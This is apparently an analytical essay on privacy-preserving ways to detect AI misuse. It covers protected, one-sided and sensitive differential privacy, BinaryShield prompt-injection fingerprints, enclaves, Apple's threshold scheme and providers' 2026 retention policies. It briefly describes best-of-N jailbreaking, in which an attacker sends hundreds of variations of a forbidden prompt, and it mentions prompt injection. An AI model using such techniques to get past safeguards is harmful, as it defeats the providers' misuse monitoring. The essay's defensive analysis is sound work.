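Differential privacy protects an attacker's data as strongly as anyone else's, so it rules out reliably flagging one person. Kearns and colleagues objected to giving terrorists the same privacy rights as other people, and in 2015 they proposed protected differential privacy, which protects only part of the population. Two later definitions, one-sided differential privacy and sensitive privacy, also give some people less protection, but they choose those people differently.

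### Protected and targeted people

Kearns and colleagues model a network of people and their contacts with each other, such as phone calls or emails. An agency has the whole network and wants to find the members of a targeted group, for example terrorists or people with a contagious disease. Everyone else belongs to the protected group. Each person's status is fixed, but the agency can learn it only through a check, such as surveillance, a background investigation or a medical test. These checks take so many resources that the agency can make only roughly as many as there are targets, so it has to use the contacts to decide whom to check.

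A person's private data are their contacts. Two networks are neighbours if everyone has the same status in both and only one protected person's contacts differ, in any way. An algorithm satisfies ε-protected differential privacy if the ordinary inequality, with δ = 0, holds for all neighbours in this narrower sense.

Neighbouring networks never differ in anyone's status or in a contact between two targets, so the definition does not limit what the output reveals about a person's status or about those contacts. The bound on flagging one person no longer applies, because it relies on comparing a dataset that contains a guilty account with one that doesn't.

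The output is a list of confirmed targets, who may then be arrested or quarantined. Such a list can expose people who are not on it. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of someone with a rare, stigmatised disease who has discussed it with two doctors, an uncle who is a specialist and a small-town doctor. If police arrest both doctors for fraud related to the disease, the neighbours may wonder what connects them and guess that it is the patient.

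### How the search works

The search algorithm starts from one known target:

1. Check the contacts of known targets, beginning with those who have the most links to them. Add anyone who turns out to be a target, and check that person's contacts too. Continue until all the remaining contacts have turned out to be protected.
2. Give every unchecked person a score for closeness to the known targets, such as how many of their contacts are also contacts of a known target. Add Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to each score.
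3. Check people in order of their noisy scores until one is a target, then return to step 1. Stop after finding k clusters, where a cluster is a group of targets who are connected through other targets.

The first step has an ε of zero even though it adds no noise. Suppose Bob is a known target whose contacts are Carol, also a target, and Alice, who is protected. The algorithm checks both of them and adds Carol to the list. If Alice had completely different contacts, the algorithm might never check her, but it would still reach Carol through Bob. The link between Bob and Carol joins two targets, so it is the same in all neighbouring networks, and the algorithm produces the same list in each.

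The danger comes when the search moves to a new cluster. Suppose Dave is a target whose only connection to Bob's cluster is through Alice. Without noise, Dave's appearance on the list straight after Bob and Carol could suggest that Alice knows people in both clusters. With the score in step 2, Alice can change Dave's result by at most 1, so Δ = 1 and a little noise is enough to hide her. A score that counted all paths of up to three links would need far more noise, because the bound on Δ would be 20,000 if each person had at most 100 contacts.

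Kearns and colleagues prove that a search that finds k clusters satisfies (k − 1)ε-protected differential privacy. The first cluster adds nothing to the bound on privacy loss, and each later one adds ε, regardless of how many targets the search finds or how many innocent people it checks.

The noise in this theorem is probably too small. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, a later version by Kearns, Roth and colleagues in PNAS, states the theorem with noise of scale Δ/ε, but the proof in its appendix uses 4Δ/ε. That proof uses half of ε for a rule that stops the search when it finds nobody. The stopping point needs noise too, because the number of innocent people ahead of the next target depends on private contacts. If Alice may have up to 100 contacts, replacing all of them could change the scores of 201 people, including Alice. At ε = 0.2, the noise on the stopping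 point would then have a scale of about 2,000 checks, which could exceed the agency's budget.

### Tests on film and research networks

Kearns and colleagues tested the search on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked by appearing in the same films, and one of 956,043 researchers, linked by writing papers together. Neither network has a targeted group, so they simulated one with an infection that started with one person and spread for several rounds, passing to each contact with a fixed probability. Some infected people then became immune at random, which broke the group into separate clusters. Those still infected were the targets.

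They ran the private search 200 times with noise of scale 20 and compared it with the same search without noise. They describe only the results for the film network and say the others were similar.

When one cluster contained most of the targets, the private search did almost as well as the non-private one, because the two behave identically inside a cluster. The risk multiplier, e^((k−1)ε), levelled off at about 1.17, which corresponds to about three moves to a new cluster. With several medium-sized clusters, the private search fell further behind on average, although the noise occasionally led it to a cluster sooner. When the targets were scattered in small clusters, both searches mostly checked innocent people and found few targets. The multiplier stayed below 2 in all three cases.

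These multipliers assume the smaller noise requirement. Under the appendix's proof, noise of scale 20 gives each new cluster an ε of 0.1 rather than 0.05, or 0.2 with the stopping rule. The multiplier of 1.17 would then be about 1.4 or 1.9, which is still fairly good protection. A bigger problem is that the simulated targets spread along the network's own links. Closeness to a known target was therefore bound to be a useful clue, and the tests can't show whether it would be one for real offenders.

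### Applying the definition to AI misuse

Chatbot users talk to a model, not to each other, so their conversations do not form a contact network. A provider could build one by linking accounts that share a payment card, a device or a long identical prompt. The first step of the search from one account in a spam ring could then find the rest of the ring with ε = 0. But it would also check every innocent account with the same link. If the ring had copied its prompt from a popular website, 5,000 other people might have used it too, and the provider would check all their accounts.

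Lone offenders have no links to follow, so each one is a separate cluster. At an ε of 0.1 per cluster, finding 200 of them, about as many as OpenAI referred to the police in one quarter, would give a total ε of about 20. The closeness scores also wouldn't help find them.

The model works only if a person's status never changes and the check of that status is never wrong, and neither condition holds for misuse. OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and the company now says that its newer criteria would have led to a referral. So the same conversations would put the same person in the protected group under the old policy and in the targeted group under the new one. A user's status can also change over time, since a harmless user may start to plan an attack or a criminal may take over an innocent person's account.

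A blood test can establish that someone is infected without using their list of contacts. Checking whether someone is misusing a chatbot usually means examining their conversations, which are the private data. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether a rigorous guarantee is possible when people's status depends on their private data.

If the check is imperfect, the provider can define "targeted" in two ways, and neither protects innocent people who are flagged. If "targeted" means truly dangerous, the guarantee fails whenever the check flags an innocent person, because that person would not have been flagged if their conversations had been different. If "targeted" means flagged by the check, the guarantee can hold, but only because it excludes everyone flagged by mistake, and none of them could know in advance that they would be excluded.

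The definition also doesn't restrict who can be a target. The proof holds whether the targets are terrorists or a government's critics, so the fairness of the guarantee depends on how they are chosen.

### Checking everyone

Kearns and colleagues point out in their appendix that a trivial algorithm satisfies their definition with ε = 0. It checks every person in the network and lists all the targets. Since it never uses the contacts, changing them can't affect the list. They reject this algorithm because so many checks could be too expensive, and because running background checks on a whole population may be indefensible.

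Expense is much less of an obstacle for an AI provider, whose classifiers can process conversations automatically. If such a classifier never made a mistake, the provider could scan everyone, name only the guilty and truthfully advertise ε = 0 for all innocent users, without needing the search algorithm or the noise. Even if employees read every conversation, ε would still be zero, because protected differential privacy limits what the published list reveals about protected people, not what the provider reads.

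In the PNAS version, Kearns and colleagues describe the checks as a loss of privacy even when nobody notices them, and borrow the legal scholar Daniel Solove's term "intrusion". Adding more noise in their algorithm hides people's contacts better but makes the scores less informative, so the agency typically has to examine more innocent people before it finds the next target.

The privacy guarantees also assume that the checks stay secret. If investigators interview a person's friends and colleagues, the fact that they chose to check that person may already reveal something about the person's contacts. A provider that suspended accounts during a review would have the same problem, even if it later restored those of innocent users.

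In chatbot misuse detection, the leak this definition prevents is probably minor. Providers rarely name the people they ban, and an outsider who learned two names could seldom work out which innocent user connected them. Most users have more reason to care whether a stranger at the company reads their conversations, which human reviewers already do for flagged accounts.

### One-sided differential privacy

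*One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) uses a policy function to classify records, rather than people in a network, as sensitive or non-sensitive. The rule can come from the law, the data holder's policy or people's own preferences, so it might protect all minors, or everyone who has opted out of sharing. The guarantee covers replacing a sensitive record with any other record, but not replacing a non-sensitive one, which is why the definition is one-sided.

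Publishing all the non-sensitive records and withholding the others would let an observer infer that a missing record is sensitive. Suppose a building's tracking system hides people only while they are in the smokers' lounge. If Alice looks for Bob and the system returns nothing, she knows he is in the lounge. Doudalis and colleagues call this an exclusion attack, and they prevent it by withholding some non-sensitive records as well. Their algorithm publishes each non-sensitive record with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is 63% at ε = 1 and 9.5% at ε = 0.1. A sensitive record is always missing, while a non-sensitive one is missing with probability e^(−ε). Noticing that a record is missing therefore increases an observer's estimate of the odds that it is sensitive by a factor of at most e^ε.

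If a provider with a perfect classifier marked misuse as non-sensitive, it could name 63% of guilty accounts at ε = 1 with no false flags. At the same ε, ordinary differential privacy would let it name at most 0.027% with a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000. For counts of guilty accounts, Doudalis and colleagues use noise that can only lower the result. At ε = 1, a count of 40 would average 39 after noise and never exceed 40, so noise alone could not push it over a threshold.

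But the algorithm leaves 37% of the guilty accounts unnamed only so that observers can't conclude that everyone missing from the list is innocent. Few innocent users need protection from that conclusion. One-sided differential privacy makes more sense when revealing that a record is sensitive would cause harm, as with Bob in the smokers' lounge.

The proof of protection against exclusion attacks also assumes that records are statistically independent, as *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) notes. Accounts in a campaign are not independent, so the proof does not cover them.

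Under this definition, whoever writes the policy function decides who gets protection. For misuse detection, that would have to be the provider or a legislator, because if users chose for themselves, every offender could opt for protection.

### Sensitive privacy

Sometimes a record is suspicious only in comparison with other records. *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) proposes sensitive privacy for such cases. In its main example, a record is an anomaly if at most β records, including itself, lie within a distance r of it. A record is sensitive if it is normal, or if adding or removing up to k records could make it normal. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by one sensitive record. Normal and nearly normal records therefore have the full protection of differential privacy, while other anomalies generally have less protection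 the further they are from normal.

Removing a lone record usually removes the anomaly, so an algorithm with ordinary differential privacy must have an error rate of at least 1/(1 + e^ε) either with the record or without it. At ε = 0.1, that minimum is 47.5%. Under sensitive privacy, the chance of an error can fall exponentially as a record gets further from normal.

On 284,807 credit card transactions, with ε = 0.1, the new method identified 99.7% of the anomalies, compared with 52.5% for the best differentially private algorithm. These anomalies were the 103 transactions that the β and r rule selects without noise, so the result shows that noise hardly changes the rule's selections, but not whether the rule finds fraud. The method did worse on smaller datasets. On 11,183 mammography records, only 20% of the records it labelled as anomalies were anomalies under the rule.

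The method answers a question about one record at a time, and the ε values of separate questions add up when the records are close together. A provider that asked about 1,000 similar conversations at ε = 0.1 each would have a guarantee of only ε = 100. Asif and colleagues leave finding every anomaly in a dataset to future work.

In *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy*, Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou (2021) present sensitive privacy as a solution to the problem that Kearns and colleagues left open, and criticise protected differential privacy for fixing its groups without regard to the data. Their definition lets a person's status depend on the data, but it relies on rarity, which is a poor guide to misuse. Suppose a provider compares the embeddings of conversations, with one conversation per account and β = 30. A ring of forty accounts that send almost identical prompts would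 count as normal and have full protection, while someone asking about a very rare disease might have little. If the provider raised β to 100, the ring would become an anomaly, but so would any harmless interest shared by fewer than 100 people. Someone running such a ring who knew β could also gain protection by opening more accounts.

(Asif and colleagues make one objection to the one-sided definition that seems mistaken. They describe an algorithm that always gives one answer when a sensitive record is present and the other answer when it is absent, and say that the one-sided definition permits it. It doesn't, because any answer that is possible with the sensitive record must also be possible after its replacement. The definition does allow an output to prove that a sensitive record is absent.)

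In sensitive privacy, experts in the field choose β and r, or estimate them from the data, and k sets the size of the margin around normal records. The 2021 paper shows how much the protection depends on these choices. The general definition accepts any rule for what counts as normal. Under a rule that counts nothing as normal, nobody has any protection, and an algorithm that publishes exact answers satisfies the definition. Another rule could count every record as normal whenever the total number of records is odd. Every record is then always within one step of being normal, and the definition is the same as ordinary differential privacy. A provider that advertised sensitive privacy with a small ε would therefore also have to publish its rule before users could tell whether the guarantee covered them.

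## Keeping conversations from the provider itself

The sparse vector technique assumes a trustworthy curator, and in misuse monitoring the curator is normally the provider. The guarantee does not stop an employee from opening the provider's database, a hacker from copying it or a court from demanding it. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said this did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because it never had their data.

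A chatbot provider's model must process a message to answer it, but the provider can choose how long to keep the text afterwards and which programs and people can read it.

### Adding noise before sharing

In local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise to its data before sending it, so nobody has to trust a curator. Randomised response works this way. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the results are less useful than those of central methods, which add noise after combining the data.

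For rare misuse, the loss of accuracy is severe. Suppose a million accounts each report whether they asked about a certain topic, using randomised response with ε = 1. The estimated count would have a standard error of about 960 accounts, whereas a curator who added Laplace noise to the true count would be off by 1 on average. If every account answered 1,000 such questions with a total ε of 1, the standard error of each count would be about a million, as large as the number of accounts. Asking each account only one question, chosen at random, would reduce the error to about 30,000, which is still too large to detect a campaign of forty accounts.

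AboveThreshold can't easily keep conversations from the provider, because it needs a curator to keep the noisy threshold secret. Without a curator, every account has to send an answer about every topic, including topics that fall below the threshold.

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, add noise to individual suspicious prompts instead of counts. They work at Microsoft, and their system is for companies that run several AI services with strict rules against sharing user data between them. If one service detects a prompt injection, a text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions, it can't show the prompt to the others. BinaryShield lets it send them a fingerprint:

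1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details in the prompt with placeholders.
2. A model turns the remaining text into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. The system keeps only the sign of each number, which leaves 768 bits.
4. It flips each bit with probability 1/(e^α + 1), where α sets the amount of noise, and sends the result to the other services.
5. Those services compare it with fingerprints of their own past prompts and look for ones that differ in few bits.

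Gill and colleagues tested whether the fingerprints could match an attack to a paraphrase of it. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. A perfect system scores 1, and SimHash, an older fingerprinting method, scored 0.77.

| α | Bits flipped | F1 score | ε for a whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.65 | 192 |
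| 1 | 27% | 0.80 | 768 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.90 | 1,152 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.94 | 1,536 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.95 | 2,304 |

The last column follows from the definition of differential privacy. Gill and colleagues describe α as a budget per bit, but replacing one prompt with another can change all 768 bits, so the guarantee for a prompt is ε = 768α. An ε of 1,536 gives no practical guarantee. For an ε of 1 per prompt, α would have to be about 0.0013. The system would then flip 383.75 bits on average, almost as many as the 384 expected if it replaced the fingerprint with coin flips. The other services could not match anything.

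The bound on flagging one account applies again here, to a single prompt. At α = 2, the noise changes about 92 bits of a fingerprint, while two random fingerprints differ in about 384. An observer who guesses the text of a prompt can therefore compute its fingerprint and confirm the guess with almost complete certainty. The other services search for attacks in much the same way, so enough noise to stop the observer from confirming a guess would also stop them from finding an attack. For text that nobody could guess, redaction and the loss of detail in the third step probably protect the user more than the noise does.

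The accuracy figures also come from a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless pairs. At α = 2, 92% of the reported matches were correct and the system found 95% of the true ones. This implies it wrongly matched about 8% of the harmless pairs. At that rate, a search through a million harmless prompts would produce about 80,000 false matches. In a more realistic test, Gill and colleagues hid attacks among up to 100,000 prompts, mostly from real chatbot users, and ranked the closest matches. They report 79.2% accuracy at this scale, or 93% of what ordinary embeddings achieved.

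BinaryShield can pass on a warning about a single attack, which a private count cannot do. But it protects the prompt only from other services, since the service that flagged the prompt still has the full text.

### Running the gate inside an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can take the curator's place. It lets a program compute on data that the machine's operator can't read, and the hardware can prove to outsiders which program is running. The system that Cheu and colleagues built at Google uses enclaves to study how people use AI tools. In one example, it finds out what kinds of conversation people record with Google's Recorder app. It works as follows:

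1. The user's device encrypts the data and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the data, the ε and δ they must use, and how many times they may use it.
2. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, gives the decryption keys only to programs that match the policy. Before uploading anything, the device checks that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log.
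3. A language model from Google's Gemma family labels each upload separately, for example with a topic. The system clears the model's memory after each one.
4. The system limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the labels and adds noise. Only these differentially private totals leave the enclaves.

Users don't have to trust Google about what runs on its machines, because anyone can build the programs from their published source code and compare the result with the log. The system adds no more noise than a trusted curator would. The public policy does not fix the model's instructions, but even if an analyst told the model to look for one particular user, the noise would still hide the effect of that user's upload on the totals.

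Cheu and colleagues assume that the provider may try to spy on its users, which rules out some shortcuts that would be safe with an honest curator. Suppose the system set its noise according to the 83rd percentile of the number of topics per upload. The provider could mix Alice's encrypted upload with 82 fake uploads that have one topic and 17 that have two. The percentile would be 1 if Alice's upload has one topic and 2 if it has two. Google's system estimates the percentile with a differentially private algorithm on a random subset of the uploads and computes the totals from the rest, so the two privacy losses aren't added together. Fake accounts defeat minimum group sizes like Clio's in the same way.

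A misuse gate could probably run in such a system. The key service records how much privacy budget remains, and the provider can't erase that record without destroying the keys to the data. This would prevent the provider from quietly restarting a gate that had used up its ten alerts. However, the service does not keep the record secret, so the gate would have to store its noisy threshold elsewhere, such as in an encrypted file. The protected unit would also have to change, because Google's system currently protects a single upload. Cheu and colleagues plan to support units such as one user's data for a week.

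Users would still have to trust the chip manufacturer not to collude with the provider. Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, such as the length of encrypted data, a program's running time and its pattern of memory use. Cheu and colleagues leave these leaks to future work. The provider is well placed to exploit such weaknesses because the machines are in its own buildings. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from current Intel and AMD enclaves through a device attached to the computer's memory.

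The restrictions on hardware could also make the classifier worse by limiting it to a small model, which will probably make more mistakes than a large one. Google's production system used Gemma models with 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors, and Cheu and colleagues were still adding support for graphics chips and models with more than 20 billion parameters.

Google's system also receives data that users' devices have already encrypted, while a chatbot provider normally receives messages it can read. Running the gate in an enclave would therefore help little unless the chatbot also ran in one or the provider deleted its copy of the messages after replying. The first option is feasible at some scale, since Cheu and colleagues cite Meta and Apple as already running language models on sensitive data in enclaves.

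If an enclave released only noisy totals, nobody could investigate an alert. In principle, the access policy could allow investigators to open matching conversations after an alert and keep all others closed. Users could read that rule before sending anything, and the hardware would enforce it, which is much stronger than a promise from the provider. Differential privacy would still not protect the opened conversations.

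### Apple's cryptographic threshold

In 2021, Apple designed a system to find known images of child abuse among photos stored in iCloud. The system would have kept matches secret until an account had enough of them.

1. The user's phone computed a hash of each photo, a short code that stays the same after small changes such as resizing.
2. The phone compared it with a scrambled list of hashes of known abuse images, in such a way that the phone could not tell whether there was a match.
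3. It uploaded the photo with an encrypted voucher, which contained a low-resolution copy of the photo and one share of a secret key for that account.
4. Apple's server could obtain the share only if the photo matched. With about 30 shares, it could reconstruct the key and open the vouchers of the matching photos, and a reviewer would then look at the copies.

The standard way to split a key like this uses a polynomial. To require 30 shares, the phone picks a random polynomial of degree 29 whose value at zero is the key, and each share is one point on the curve. Thirty points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, but with 29 points every possible key is still equally likely. Apple therefore could not have opened the vouchers early, even if an employee or a court had wanted it to. Phones would also have sent fake matches so that Apple could not count the real ones before the account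 reached the threshold.

Apple's threshold differs from a differentially private one because it has no noise. Apple can't view any of an account's matches when there are 29, but one more match lets it view all 30, and no finite ε bounds that change. Without noise, the system can reliably flag a single guilty account, which is impossible under the earlier bound for differential privacy. Apple aimed for fewer than one false flag per trillion accounts a year. It assumed that one innocent photo in a million would match, so 100,000 innocent photos would produce 0.1 false matches on average, and reaching 30 would be practically impossible if the errors were independent.

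That calculation would not carry over to chatbots, because their classifiers' errors are not independent. A keen Dungeons & Dragons player could reach 30 false matches within weeks. Apple was looking for copies of particular images, while a chatbot provider has to recognise dangerous intentions in new text.

A threshold of 30 per account would also miss most of the cases that providers care about. The Florida woman allegedly made her threat in a single message. In a campaign of forty accounts with one matching conversation each, no account would come close to 30. A provider could instead split one key among all the accounts that send the same content, so that the content unlocks once any 30 of them have sent it. The browser company Brave has a protocol of this kind, called STAR, for collecting statistics. It would work against a spam ring that reuses an identical prompt, but it has the same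 weakness as minimum group sizes, since a provider with 29 fake accounts could unlock a single real user's content.

Apple postponed the system within weeks of announcing it and abandoned it in December 2022. Critics had objected that a government could pressure the company to add other images to the list. The cryptography could not have prevented that, because it controls how many matches Apple needs before it can inspect an account, not what counts as a match.

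### The dispute over retention in 2026

AI companies have taken a simpler approach for some business customers by changing where conversations are stored and who holds the keys. Many of these customers had zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic made an exception to this on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires it to keep all prompts and outputs of these models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them.

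Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, and later added the theft of customers' login details. A system that examines each request and then discards it can't link the requests in such an attack. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential.

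By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless they are flagged or the law requires it to keep them. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years.

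Many customers could not accept the data retention requirement. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. Banks, hospitals and law firms feared breaking privacy rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to test Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

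OpenAI responded on 19 August with Private Safety Processing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agrees that some risks show only across several interactions. Its head of product policy gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Private Safety Processing lets OpenAI's automated systems look for such patterns in records that its staff can't open.

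*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article from the consulting firm Convective, describes a system that encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days when a classifier refers an interaction or a sampling rule selects it. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy. If the automated review finds a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert. The customer may then share the text with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a suspension. The exception is images that may show child abuse, which OpenAI still keeps for human review.

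At the start of September, Anthropic announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. The flags go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, nobody at Anthropic reads the flags, so the customer has to find people to deal with them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

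The main arrangements now differ as follows.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who receives a signal | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Customer | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Customer, and OpenAI in limited form | Customer's staff |
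| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Customer, and OpenAI in limited form | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI reviewers |

Anthropic has kept its rule, contrary to the headline of Willing's article. Its *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default, and the company extended the rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible companies can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, but Anthropic may withdraw this option. In the new system, customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate choices, so a company that wants to keep Anthropic's reviewers out presumably has to select fully automated review as well.

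OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI's promise of zero retention also has conditions. In its developer documentation, it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. It can then move them to Private Retention, or to Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI staff may read conversations that its classifiers flag. The two companies' rules are therefore more similar than their announcements suggest.

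### What these arrangements leave to trust

The two companies' announcements and help pages offer no differential privacy guarantee for these arrangements. The alerts they describe could not have a small ε, because they flag individual customers. A category such as "cyberattack, high severity" reveals much less than the conversation behind it, but it can still reveal something sensitive, for example that a bank is testing its own defences.

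The promises mostly concern what employees can see. Software still has to decrypt and read the records to find a pattern, wherever they are stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, which appeared before OpenAI published its white paper on the system, notes that neither company had explained how this works or released an independent audit. Google's enclaves let outsiders check which program processes the data, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement describes an equivalent. Customer-held keys protect against theft of the provider's files and let the customer stop future access, but by themselves they can't show what the provider's software does with the text while it has permission to read it.

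Sending the flags only to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with stolen login details, but it alerts the attacker when the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement still cover customers with temporary zero retention, and they will presumably cover Enterprise Frontier Safeguards too. But Anthropic demanded 30 days of records because safeguards like those classifiers have blind spots.

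If customers hold the records, a campaign spread across many companies could also go unnoticed, since each company sees only its own alerts. To help with this, each customer's system could report whether it had a certain type of alert that week, and a private gate could show Anthropic that many customers had the same problem without revealing which ones. One customer could change the total by at most 1. A trusted party or enclave would have to collect the reports. With the settings used earlier, at ε = 1 and ten alerts a year, the gate would reliably detect such a campaign on its first day only if it affected about 218 more customers than usual. A company with a few thousand large customers might never see a campaign that large.

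None of this applies to most people who use chatbots. Axios reports that OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing to eligible businesses and developers, and that people with Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts keep their existing data settings. Anthropic's 30-day rule changed nothing for individual subscribers because the company already stored their conversations.
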